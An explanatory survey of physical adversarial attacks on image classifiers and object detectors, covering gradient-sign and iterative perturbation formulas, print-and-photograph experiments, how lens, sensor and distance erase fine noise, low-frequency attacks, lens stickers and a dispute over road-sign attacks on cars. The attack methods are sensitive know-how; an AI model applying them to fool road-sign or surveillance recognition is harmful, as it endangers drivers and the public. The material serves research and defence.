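# Physical adversarial patterns: why fine noise is lost at distance and how attackers disguise the coarser patterns that survive

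## Adversarial examples and the step from image files to printed objects

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design that causes an image-recognition system to give a wrong output for the object that carries it. Cars, surveillance systems and phone apps use neural networks to identify what is in front of a camera, and someone with no access to the software can try to fool them by putting a sticker on a sign or wearing a patterned shirt. Research on these patterns grew out of the earlier discovery that a change to an image file too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel the picture. Getting the same effect from a real object seen from a distance is much harder, and this difficulty explains much of how physical patterns look.

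The systems under attack are mostly classifiers and detectors. An image classifier reads a whole picture as a grid of numbers and assigns it one label from a fixed list, with a probability. An object detector finds several things in one picture and draws a box round each, with its own label and confidence score. Classifiers are easier to fool. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) notes that a classifier gives only one label per picture, so a strong enough pattern anywhere in the picture can override the rest. An attacker trying to fool a detector has to defeat it in many boxes of different sizes, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

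### Faint changes in an image file

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a picture a label they chose, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and every picture they tried.

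Adversarial perturbations lower accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial examples built against one digit classifier also caused errors in others, at rates from 2% to 87%.

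*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why such small changes are enough, using a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and an attacker changes each of n pixels by ε in the harmful direction, the total shifts by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny.

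Suppose a classifier gives each pixel of a grey 100-by-100 picture a weight of size 0.01, and a score above zero means "stop sign". The clean picture scores +20. Moving every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, each in the harmful direction, lowers the score by 1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, to −80. If the directions were random, the score would change by only about 1, because the changes would mostly cancel. The attack therefore depends on thousands of small changes reaching the classifier with the right sign.

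Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not simple weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same argument to apply. This is one of several proposed explanations. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, group them into three families and find no consensus.

In a deep network the gradient takes the place of the weights. Let J(x, y) be the cost, a number that rises as the network's output for picture x moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one step of size ε:

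x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 120, 121 and 119. If the signs are +, − and + and ε is 4, the new values are 124, 117 and 123, so an almost even patch of grey becomes slightly uneven. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step about as big as the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit file can store, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier, gave to a photograph.

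Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into many small ones. After each step of size α they recomputed the gradient and clipped any pixel that had strayed more than ε from its original value:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

They set α to 1 and, for ε = 16, took 20 steps. In a variant, they stepped towards the label that the network ranked as least likely for the picture, so that it would mistake a dog for an aeroplane instead of another breed of dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the iterative procedure as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which is now its usual name. A strong version can take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives an upper limit of thousands of steps for measuring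 a network's robustness accurately.

The norm bound ε limits the size of the perturbation, measured here as the largest change to any pixel (the L∞ norm). Other bounds limit the number of altered pixels (L0) or the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures (L2). Goodfellow and colleagues justified the limit by the precision of the data, arguing that a classifier should not respond to a change too small for the sensor or file to record. Most later work uses the bound as a proxy for whether people can see the change. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents it this way.

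The bound guarantees only that no pixel in the file differs from the original by more than ε. Kurakin and colleagues limited ε to 16 out of 255 levels because they judged that such changes look like slight noise at most, but they did not test this with viewers. The guarantee does not cover printed or photographed copies, because printers and lenses also change pixel values. Perturbations that are spread over the pixels as faint, meaningless variation and kept small by a numerical limit are called noise-based perturbations.

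### Kinds of attack and how researchers score them

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong label and is harder to achieve. Against an object detector, an attacker may prefer a hiding attack, in which the detector draws no box around the object.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, beyond perhaps the ability to submit pictures and read the outputs. The formulas above require white-box access because they use the gradient. Without that access, an attacker can build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. NIST still considers defences limited, with the more promising ones reducing accuracy or requiring a great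 deal of computation.

Attackers can also drop the norm bound. A patch is a printed pattern that covers one area, with little or no limit on how much it changes that area. It replaces the pixels it covers, whereas a noise-based perturbation changes each pixel slightly. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced a printable version that works in any scene and makes a classifier output a chosen label, most famously "toaster".

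The usual score for all of these is the attack success rate, which is the number of adversarial examples that have the intended effect divided by the number tested. Physical attacks are normally scored by video frame, so a hiding attack that makes a detector miss a sign in 60 frames out of 100 scores 60%. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) stresses the need for a baseline under the same conditions. Detectors miss some distant or badly lit objects even with no pattern on them, and a raw success rate counts those misses as successes for the attack.

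### The first printed test

Earlier researchers who fooled neural networks with tiny perturbations had assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues asked whether the perturbation would survive being printed and photographed with a phone. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, who printed adversarial eyeglass frames, had submitted their work earlier, but it appeared later.

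The researchers printed clean and adversarial pictures in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet, and photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. Software used the codes to straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures at their original size. The researchers then ran these pictures through Inception v3, the classifier they had used to compute the perturbations. They had not adjusted the perturbations to allow for the camera. They tested 102 pictures for each combination of method and ε.

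Their main measure was the destruction rate. Among pictures that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when perturbed, it is the share that the classifier got right again after printing and photographing. For randomly chosen pictures, counting only the classifier's first-choice label, the rates were:

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
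| Iterative | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least-likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-label method was the most effective attack on image files but the least effective once the pictures were printed. At ε = 16 it cut the classifier's accuracy to 1.0% on the files, compared with 36.3% for the one-step method. After printing, accuracy was 60.0% on the least-likely-label pictures but almost unchanged, at 36.4%, on the one-step pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which are easier to destroy because they depend on exact relationships between pixels. A further trial, using only pictures that had fooled the classifier with high confidence as files, supports this explanation. It measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial pictures that no longer fool the classifier after printing.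 At ε = 16, selecting pictures this way lowered the rate to 5.1% for the one-step method but raised it to 60.0% for the iterative method.

About two-thirds of the strongest one-step adversarial pictures fooled the classifier through the camera, but the classifier also got about a fifth of the clean photographs wrong. One of the weakest attacks, the least-likely-label method at ε = 4, had almost no effect through the camera, with accuracy of 75.8% on photographs of adversarial pictures and 76.8% on photographs of clean ones. The experiment shows that some faint perturbations survive a camera. It also gives early evidence that the faintest and most finely tuned ones mostly do not.

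To find out which changes undid adversarial examples, Kurakin and colleagues applied single distortions to 1,000 image files. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and ordinary iterative examples. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid far more, reaching 80% to 90% for iterative methods. This suggests that losing fine detail in the camera contributes to the failure of printed examples. In a small black-box demonstration, the researchers also showed several prints to a phone app running a different model. The app's labels changed from right to wrong, but they gave no success rate.

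The viewing conditions favored the attacker. The team took all the photographs under normal indoor lighting, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. They deliberately let angle, light and distance vary a little, but they did not test extremes or report distances, so the results cannot show how the effect weakens as the camera moves away. The QR codes also gave the software the exact position of every picture, which it would not have on a street. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* concludes that the prints seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle.

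Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed six pictures, photographed them with an iPhone and ran the photographs through a ResNet-50 classifier, which got five of the six clean prints right. After an ordinary iterative attack at ε = 4, the classifier got none of the image files right but three of the prints. They then changed the attack so that at each step they printed and photographed the current version, computed the loss on the photograph, and applied the gradient as though printing and photographing had changed nothing. At the same ε = 4, the classifier now got none of the six photographs right. An attacker who can rehearse with the actual printer and camera can therefore recover much of the effect that an ordinary perturbation loses, at least on a sheet of paper. However, six pictures is a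 very small sample, and the test did not include viewing from across a road.

### When the attacker controls only an object

Both experiments printed a whole picture, including the background, but an attacker who wants a car to misread a real sign controls much less. Most of the differences listed below come from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described them before designing their own road-sign stickers.

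- The distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches, so one fixed pattern has to work at many sizes and tilts.
- Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the sign or the lens.
- A printer can produce only some colours, and it reproduces even those with some error.
- The background is out of reach. Digital methods alter every pixel, including the scenery behind the object, whereas on a road the scenery is unknown in advance and shifts with the viewpoint.
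- People walk and drive past. If the pattern looks like tampering, someone may report it or take it down before it has any effect.

In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 150 papers. They describe a conflict between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions, in which existing methods usually give up some of one to gain another. They also observe that physical perturbations have to be stronger than digital ones for a sensor to capture them.

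An attacker who edits an image file can make the perturbation as faint as the number format allows, and every pixel of it will still reach the network. A perturbation on a physical object has to pass through a lens and a sensor first, and a change too small for people to see may also be too small for the camera to record. Eykholt and colleagues call this a physical limit on imperceptibility. The limit depends on the camera.

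## What distance and a camera do to a fine pattern

A printed pattern passes through a printer, air, a lens, a sensor and several stages of software before it reaches a network. Some of these lower the contrast of the whole pattern by about the same factor. Others mainly remove fine detail, and they remove more of it as the camera moves away.

Spatial frequency is how quickly a pattern varies across a surface or an image. It is counted in cycles, each made up of one light stripe and the dark stripe beside it, so narrower stripes have a higher spatial frequency. Any picture, even noise with no visible stripes, is mathematically a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. We can therefore mostly predict what a camera does to noise if we know what it does to stripes of each width.

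### Printer, air and lens

A hypothetical road sign 0.75 m wide has random noise printed across its face in square cells 2 mm wide. Each cell is randomly either 16 grey levels lighter or 16 levels darker than the sign underneath. Sixteen levels is the largest norm bound that Kurakin and colleagues used in their printing test.

The printer can easily handle cells of this size. At 600 dots per inch, about 47 dots fit across one cell. Colour is harder to reproduce. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed 50 colours on transparent film and compared the values in the file with the values their camera recorded. They fitted a straight line to each colour channel:

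observed = k × printed + b

The constant b shifts neighbouring cells by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change, but k multiplies that difference. If k were 0.7, two cells 32 levels apart in the file would be about 22 levels apart in the photograph, whatever their size. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that printed patches still looked different from the file even when they came from an industrial printer costing about $35,000.

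In clear weather, a few tens of metres of air make little difference. Fog and haze scatter stray light into the lens, which brightens light and dark cells alike and reduces the contrast between them. Coarse and fine patterns lose contrast about equally.

The lens is the first stage that weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. It spreads the light from each point of the sign over a small spot on the sensor, and poor focus or movement during the exposure makes the spot larger. When the spot is wider than the image of a stripe, light from the bright stripes lands on the dark ones and the pattern fades to an even grey. Wide stripes keep most of their contrast.

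### Pixels on target

The sensor then divides the image into pixels. The number of pixels that an object spans, its pixels on target, follows from similar triangles. An object of width W at distance d forms an image whose width, divided by the focal length of the lens, equals W / d. With the focal length f expressed in pixels instead of millimetres, the width of the image in pixels is:

n = W f / d

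The value of f follows from the camera's field of view. Half the picture is N / 2 pixels wide and covers half the viewing angle, so tan(FOV / 2) = (N / 2) / f, which gives:

f = N / (2 tan(FOV / 2))

For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, f = 1,920 / (2 × 0.577), or about 1,663 pixels. The 0.75 m sign then spans 0.75 × 1,663 / 10, or about 125 pixels, at 10 m. At 40 m it spans about 31 pixels.

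One pixel covers a width of d/f on the sign, or about 6 mm at 10 m and 24 mm at 40 m.

The formula assumes a lens without distortion and a sign near the middle of the picture, facing the camera. Turning the sign 60 degrees away would halve its width in pixels. The result depends on the camera as much as on the distance. If the same 1,920 pixels covered only 15 degrees, as with a telephoto lens, f would be about 7,290 and the sign would span 137 pixels at 40 m, slightly more than the wide-angle camera records at 10 m. A claim that a pattern fails "at 40 metres" is therefore hard to interpret without the camera's resolution and field of view.

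### What averaging leaves of the noise

Each pixel records the average light from the area it covers. At 10 m, a 6 mm square contains 3 × 3 = 9 of the 2 mm cells, and at 40 m a 24 mm square contains 12 × 12 = 144. Some of these cells are lighter than the sign and some are darker, so they partly cancel. The average of m independent random values is typically smaller than the values themselves by a factor of √m:

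- at 10 m, 16 / √9 ≈ 5 grey levels remain
- at 40 m, 16 / √144 ≈ 1.3 grey levels remain

For noise of amplitude A and cell size c, the general form is:

remaining amplitude ≈ A c f / d

This holds once a pixel covers more than one cell, which happens beyond about 3.3 m for 2 mm cells and this camera. After that, doubling the distance halves the noise. To keep the full 16 levels at 40 m, the attacker would need cells about 24 mm wide. Only 31 of these would fit across the sign, and a person standing near it would see a coarse pattern instead of fine grain.

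The result rests on several assumptions:

- The cells are independent of each other. Where neighbouring cells tend to match, more of the pattern survives. Where they alternate, less does: a checkerboard of 2 mm cells would keep under 2 levels at 10 m and none at 40 m, if the pixels lined up with the cells.
- Each pixel gives equal weight to everything in its square and nothing outside it. A real lens mixes in light from neighbouring squares, which leaves less of the noise.
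- Averaging works on grey levels. Cameras actually average light and convert it to grey levels afterwards, but for changes as small as 16 levels the error is minor.
- The printer reproduces all 16 levels.

The attacker chooses whether to make each cell of the pattern lighter or darker, and the attack relies on the combined effect of these choices. Averaging does more damage than the loss of contrast alone suggests, because most of the choices never reach the network. The sign carries 375 × 375 cells, or about 140,000 choices, but at 40 m the camera delivers them as 31 × 31 pixels, fewer than 1,000 values.

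A leftover difference of one or two levels is also easy to lose in the camera's own noise. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* compared consecutive pictures of an unchanged scene. In one comparison, about 72% of the pixels differed, by as much as 96 levels.

### The sampling limit and aliasing

Regular patterns need a different calculation, because a sensor does more than average them. To record a set of stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light stripe and one for the dark, a minimum called the sampling limit. In the example, the narrowest cycle the camera can record is 12 mm wide at 10 m and 48 mm at 40 m, so it can record about 62 cycles across the sign at 10 m and about 16 at 40 m.

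Finer stripes can appear in the image as a false, coarser pattern if some of their contrast survives the lens and the averaging. This effect, called aliasing, causes the shimmering bands that sometimes appear on striped shirts in video.

If the sign has stripes with a 7 mm cycle and each pixel covers 6 mm, each pixel falls six-sevenths of a cycle beyond the last. The position within the cycle therefore shifts back by one-seventh from pixel to pixel and returns to its starting point after seven pixels, so the camera records a 42 mm cycle that is not on the sign. Averaging within each pixel lowers the contrast of this false pattern to about 16% of that of the original stripes, which reduces a contrast of 16 brightness levels to 2.6.

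If the camera moves back by one metre, the false cycle becomes nearly three times as wide. Because a small change in distance alters both the pattern and its strength, an attacker who prints detail close to the sampling limit has little control over what the network receives.

### Colour reconstruction, compression and resizing

In most colour cameras, each sensor pixel measures only one colour. Half the pixels measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue, and software estimates each pixel's missing colours from its neighbours. So red and blue samples are twice as far apart as the pixels. A purely red or blue cycle has to be about 24 mm wide at 10 m, or 96 mm at 40 m, for the camera to record it properly.

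The camera's image processor then removes noise, sharpens edges and adjusts brightness. Noise removal is likely to weaken a faint, fine perturbation, since it looks much like sensor noise, but sharpening can strengthen it. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) found that processing can destroy, amplify or create adversarial patterns. Its perturbations fooled a classifier behind one camera's processor but not the same classifier behind other processors. This worked 92% of the time when the raw sensor data was altered, and a physical version aimed at one type of lens worked 90% of the time. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) proposes using this sensitivity to processing as a defence, by converting a picture to simulated raw data and back to remove adversarial patterns.

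In the next step, compression, JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of striped components. It rounds the strength of each component, generally more coarsely for the finer ones, so faint components become zero. This helps explain why JPEG compression undid so many of Kurakin and colleagues' adversarial image files.

Finally, the software resizes the picture to fit the network. If a detector takes pictures 640 pixels wide, the 1,920-pixel frame shrinks by a factor of three. The sign is then 42 pixels wide at 10 m and 10 pixels wide at 40 m. If the software averages pixels as it shrinks the frame, the random noise falls by another factor of three, to about 1.8 levels at 10 m and 0.4 at 40 m. Software that skips pixels causes more aliasing. A system that cuts out the sign and enlarges it to 224 pixels for a classifier avoids this loss, but enlarging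 a sign that is 31 pixels wide at 40 m does not restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

### Three reasons why attacks fade with distance

The calculations so far concern loss of contrast. Two other things change as the camera moves away, and any of the three can lower the attack's success rate.

Distance also changes the scale of the pattern. Blocks 100 mm wide keep nearly all their contrast at both distances in the example, but each block is about 17 pixels wide at 10 m and 4 at 40 m. Networks respond to arrangements of pixels, and an arrangement optimised at one size may have little effect at another. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that work on patches has paid little attention to scale, although it changes with distance and whenever software resizes a picture. They build patches from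 larger areas of uniform colour to address this. Cropping the image to the object and enlarging it reverses the change of scale but not the loss of contrast, so comparing results with and without enlargement would help to separate the two effects.

The object also becomes harder to recognise. A network makes more mistakes on a clean sign 31 pixels wide than on one 125 pixels wide. These mistakes inflate the score of a hiding attack, but they may lower the score of a targeted attack, because a network that fails on a blurred sign is not especially likely to choose the attacker's label.

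An experiment by Bagley and colleagues shows this last effect separately. They placed a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and filmed them from 2 m to 9 m away. The screen showed trained patches, random noise or nothing. The detector's confidence that a person was present generally fell with distance, even when the screen was blank or showed random noise. The effect of the trained patches also tended to shrink with distance. Bagley and colleagues attribute large spikes that broke the trend to factors such as lighting and losses in the imaging process.

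*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested a detector on a printed patch viewed through an iPhone camera. Average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. Average precision normally falls as objects look smaller, so the patch must have lost much of its effect. These figures do not separate the effect of lost contrast from that of the change of scale. The same is true of most tests of printed patterns at a distance, including those Lu and colleagues published in 2017.

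### Whether adversarial noise has to be fine

The camera is much less of an obstacle if a coarse perturbation can fool a network as well as a fine one. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call the idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise a common misconception. They think it arose because people cannot see the perturbations and because early defences based on blurring or JPEG compression seemed to work. Most experiments on those defences used CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

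Measurements of ordinary attacks show a lot of fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that PGD perturbations against a normally trained network had their strength spread evenly over all frequency components, whereas natural photographs have most of theirs in the coarse components. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations computed on ImageNet photographs had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. The profile stayed much the same for other attack methods and norm bounds.

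A perturbation that spreads its power evenly can still produce a rising curve, because a picture contains more fine components than coarse ones and Shao and colleagues added up all the components of equal fineness. Only a quarter of the components lie in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically, so such a perturbation has three-quarters of its power in the finer components.

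Suppose an attacker computes such a perturbation on a picture of the sign 224 pixels wide and prints it at full size. In the example, the sign covers 125 × 125 of the camera's pixels at 10 m, which can hold at most 31% of the original components, and 31 × 31 at 40 m, which can hold at most 2%. The perturbation's amplitude correspondingly falls from 16 levels to about 9 at 10 m and 2 at 40 m. The averaging formula gives the same values for cells 3.3 mm wide, the printed width of one pixel of the picture.

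However, this describes attacks that nothing steers towards coarse patterns. Yin and colleagues also added single striped patterns to pictures and found a normally trained network highly sensitive to all but the very widest stripes. They concluded that a search restricted to low frequencies would easily find adversarial examples, and that defences which only remove fine detail should not be expected to stop a determined attacker. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already demonstrated such attacks. More recently, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time, and those restricted to high frequencies succeeded 82% of the time. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces mostly coarse perturbations by passing them through the decoder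 of an image-generating network, while attacks that change pixels directly keep more fine detail.

The balance between coarse and fine also depends on the training data and the type of network, though studies disagree about the details:

- Maiya and colleagues found that normally trained CIFAR-10 networks reacted mostly to the finer parts of a perturbation, and ImageNet networks to the low and middle frequencies. The low frequencies also mattered more for recognising ImageNet pictures in the first place. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training cost about 35 points of accuracy on ImageNet but only 2 on CIFAR-10.
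- *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR networks vulnerable at both ends of the range and networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, vulnerable mainly at the low end.
- Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found that the middle and high frequencies did the damage in convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture, and reported this for Tiny ImageNet too. In vision transformers, which divide a picture into squares and compare them, the low and middle frequencies mattered more.
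- *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared normally trained transformers and found less reliance on high frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Shao and colleagues measured where a finished perturbation has its power, while Maiya and colleagues measured which parts of it most affect the output. A perturbation can have most of its power in fine detail even if much of its effect on the output comes from the coarser part. "High frequency" is also relative to the size of the picture. The finest pattern that fits in a CIFAR-10 picture has 16 cycles across it. At 40 m, the example camera can record at most about 16 cycles across the sign, so a pattern that counts as fine on CIFAR-10 could be coarse enough for the camera to record at that distance.

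Chen and colleagues removed the fine detail from adversarial pictures step by step, much as moving a camera away would. With all the detail kept, ordinary convolutional networks got 0% of the CIFAR-10 adversarial examples right. Removing some of the fine detail raised accuracy to a peak of about 40%, and removing more lowered it again because the objects became hard to recognise. When only coarse detail was left, convolutional networks had nearly the same accuracy on adversarial and clean pictures. Transformers were still 10 to 20 points less accurate on the adversarial ones, so blur alone would protect them less.

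Attackers can also plan for the loss of fine detail. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers to selected frequencies and tested them on 1,000 pictures, each 299 pixels wide. One setting kept only the lowest 128 × 128 frequency components, and another only the lowest 32 × 32. The example camera has about that many pixels for the sign at 10 m and 40 m respectively. The two settings therefore give a rough idea of what an attacker could do with only the detail the camera can record at those distances, ignoring other losses.

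Against a normally trained classifier, the low-frequency perturbations worked better than ones restricted to middle, high or random frequencies, but less well than unrestricted ones. Against classifiers trained on adversarial examples, they often worked better than unrestricted perturbations. These defended classifiers were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended classifiers were. Sharma and colleagues think the defences had mostly covered the finer perturbations that attacks normally produce.

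However, the coarse perturbations were easier to see. At a norm bound of 16 levels, Sharma and colleagues judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible, but those limited to the lowest 128 × 128 components or fewer visible. Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on larger pictures as imperceptible, but they used a bound of 4 levels. Both descriptions rest on example pictures, not tests with viewers. Together they suggest that a faint coarse perturbation can escape notice in a file, but an attacker who strengthens it to allow for printing and photography will probably make it visible.

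### A pattern stuck to the lens

A sticker on the camera lens can test this account. It is too close to be in focus, so the camera records only blurred spots with no fine detail. The spots don't shrink or fade in the picture as the camera moves away from the object. If attacks fail at a distance because the camera removes fine detail and shrinks the pattern, a sticker designed around the blur should work over a range of distances, whereas it should hardly work if they fail because adversarial patterns need fine detail.

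Li and colleagues built one from a few small coloured dots printed on transparent film. A dot on the lens blocks part of the light from each affected point of the scene and lets the rest through, so it appears as a translucent smudge. They modelled each smudge as a mixture:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × dot colour

Here α is the opacity, which is highest at the centre of the smudge and falls towards the edge. A dot with a radius of 0.025 inches (0.6 mm) gave a smudge with a radius of about 40 pixels. Below a certain size, printing smaller dots made the smudge more transparent but no narrower. Similarly, when the cells on a distant sign are already small, printing them smaller lowers their contrast in the picture instead of adding finer detail.

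Instead of designing an ideal pattern and hoping that it would survive, Li and colleagues photographed real dots, fitted the model to the results and let the attack choose only the positions and colours. They then stuck six-dot patterns on a camera and filmed objects from many angles and at several scales. In 1,000 frames of each object, a classifier gave these answers:

| Object | Attacker's label | Correct | Attacker's label given | Other |
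|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Street sign | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

On average the classifier gave the attacker's label in about 52% of frames. Poor visibility alone would hardly make it call a street sign a guitar pick 605 times in 1,000, and it never made that mistake in a separate test on clean ImageNet photographs. A few blurred spots are therefore enough for a targeted attack, and fooling a network does not require fine detail.

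Restricting the attack to blurred dots weakened it. When Li and colleagues added the dots digitally to ImageNet photographs, the six-dot pattern turned street signs into guitar picks 34% of the time. Without the restriction to printable, inconspicuous dots, another pattern turned street signs into projectors 83% of the time, but it needed opaque spots and bright colours that a transparent sticker could not reproduce.

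The video results combine frames from all distances, so they support the account less directly than results broken down by distance would. They show that the attack worked across a range of views, but not whether its success rate stayed the same as distance increased. Even if the pattern on the lens stayed the same, a more distant object would look smaller and be harder to recognise, and the spots would cover a larger share of it. The attack also requires access to the camera, which someone with only a printed sign or shirt does not have.

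## The dispute over whether printed noise fools a moving camera

In July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that printed adversarial examples were little threat to self-driving cars. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, accepted that Kurakin and colleagues' prints had fooled a classifier through a phone camera. Their objection was that a car's camera sees a road sign many times, from a changing distance. They argued in three steps:

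1. A perturbation works only at some scales. The camera has a fixed resolution, so moving it changes the pixels that reach the network, and a perturbation that works on one set of pixels fails on others.
2. An approaching car sees the sign at many distances, so it will misread the sign only along a short stretch of road.
3. A vote over frames recovers the right answer. In a rolling majority vote, the car acts on whatever answer most of its recent frames give. Lu and colleagues added that attacks are weaker from far away, so the vote would begin with a run of correct frames.

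Nobody disputes that a car sees a sign at many distances, and the vote gives the right answer whenever the car reads the sign correctly in most frames. The argument therefore depends on its first step, which Lu and colleagues tested experimentally.

### Printed signs at 0.5 and 1.5 metres

The team photographed 180 stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They cropped 100 photographs to the sign and computed perturbations against YOLO, a widely used detector that processes the whole picture in one pass. They used the fast gradient sign method, the iterative method, and L-BFGS, the search for small perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues had used. They applied the same three methods to 30 other signs, this time against a sign classifier they had trained.

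Lu and colleagues used strong perturbations because they wanted to show that even these would fail. In their tests, the fast gradient sign attack changed pixels by up to 51 levels out of 255, more than three times Kurakin and colleagues' largest bound. They reported that weaker perturbations did even worse.

They printed the clean and perturbed signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran all the photographs through YOLO, including those of signs perturbed to fool the classifier. If the printed sign filled the sheet's 210 mm width, these distances correspond to viewing a real 30-inch (762 mm) sign from about 1.8 m and 5.4 m.

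Their main measure was Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rate, which they calculated separately for each distance. Here it is the share of signs that YOLO detected again in the photograph, out of those that it had detected when clean and missed when perturbed. The results were:

| Perturbation | Computed against | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
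|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 signs) | – | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign | Detector | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | Detector | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | Detector | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| None (30 signs) | – | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign | Classifier | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative | Classifier | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS | Classifier | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

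The iterative attack on YOLO gives the clearest support for the first step, because its destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% as the camera moved back by a metre.

The published rates do not quite follow that definition. YOLO found only 11 of the 100 clean signs in the cropped files, and no whole number of signs out of 11 gives 32%. The rates match fractions of the clean prints that YOLO found in the photographs, 21 of 65 at 0.5 m and 24 of 28 at 1.5 m. If Lu and colleagues counted this way, the rate excludes every sign that YOLO missed even without a pattern, so those misses do not directly inflate it. However, the rates at the two distances then cover different sets of signs. The 28 that YOLO found at 1.5 m were probably the clearest, and these may also be the hardest to hide.

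YOLO detected 29 of the 100 iterative prints at 0.5 m and 27 at 1.5 m, while its detections of clean prints fell from 65 to 28. The perturbation therefore reduced detections by 36 at 0.5 m but by only one at 1.5 m, where YOLO missed most of the clean prints too. A car with this camera and detector would still have missed about seven in ten of the perturbed signs at either distance.

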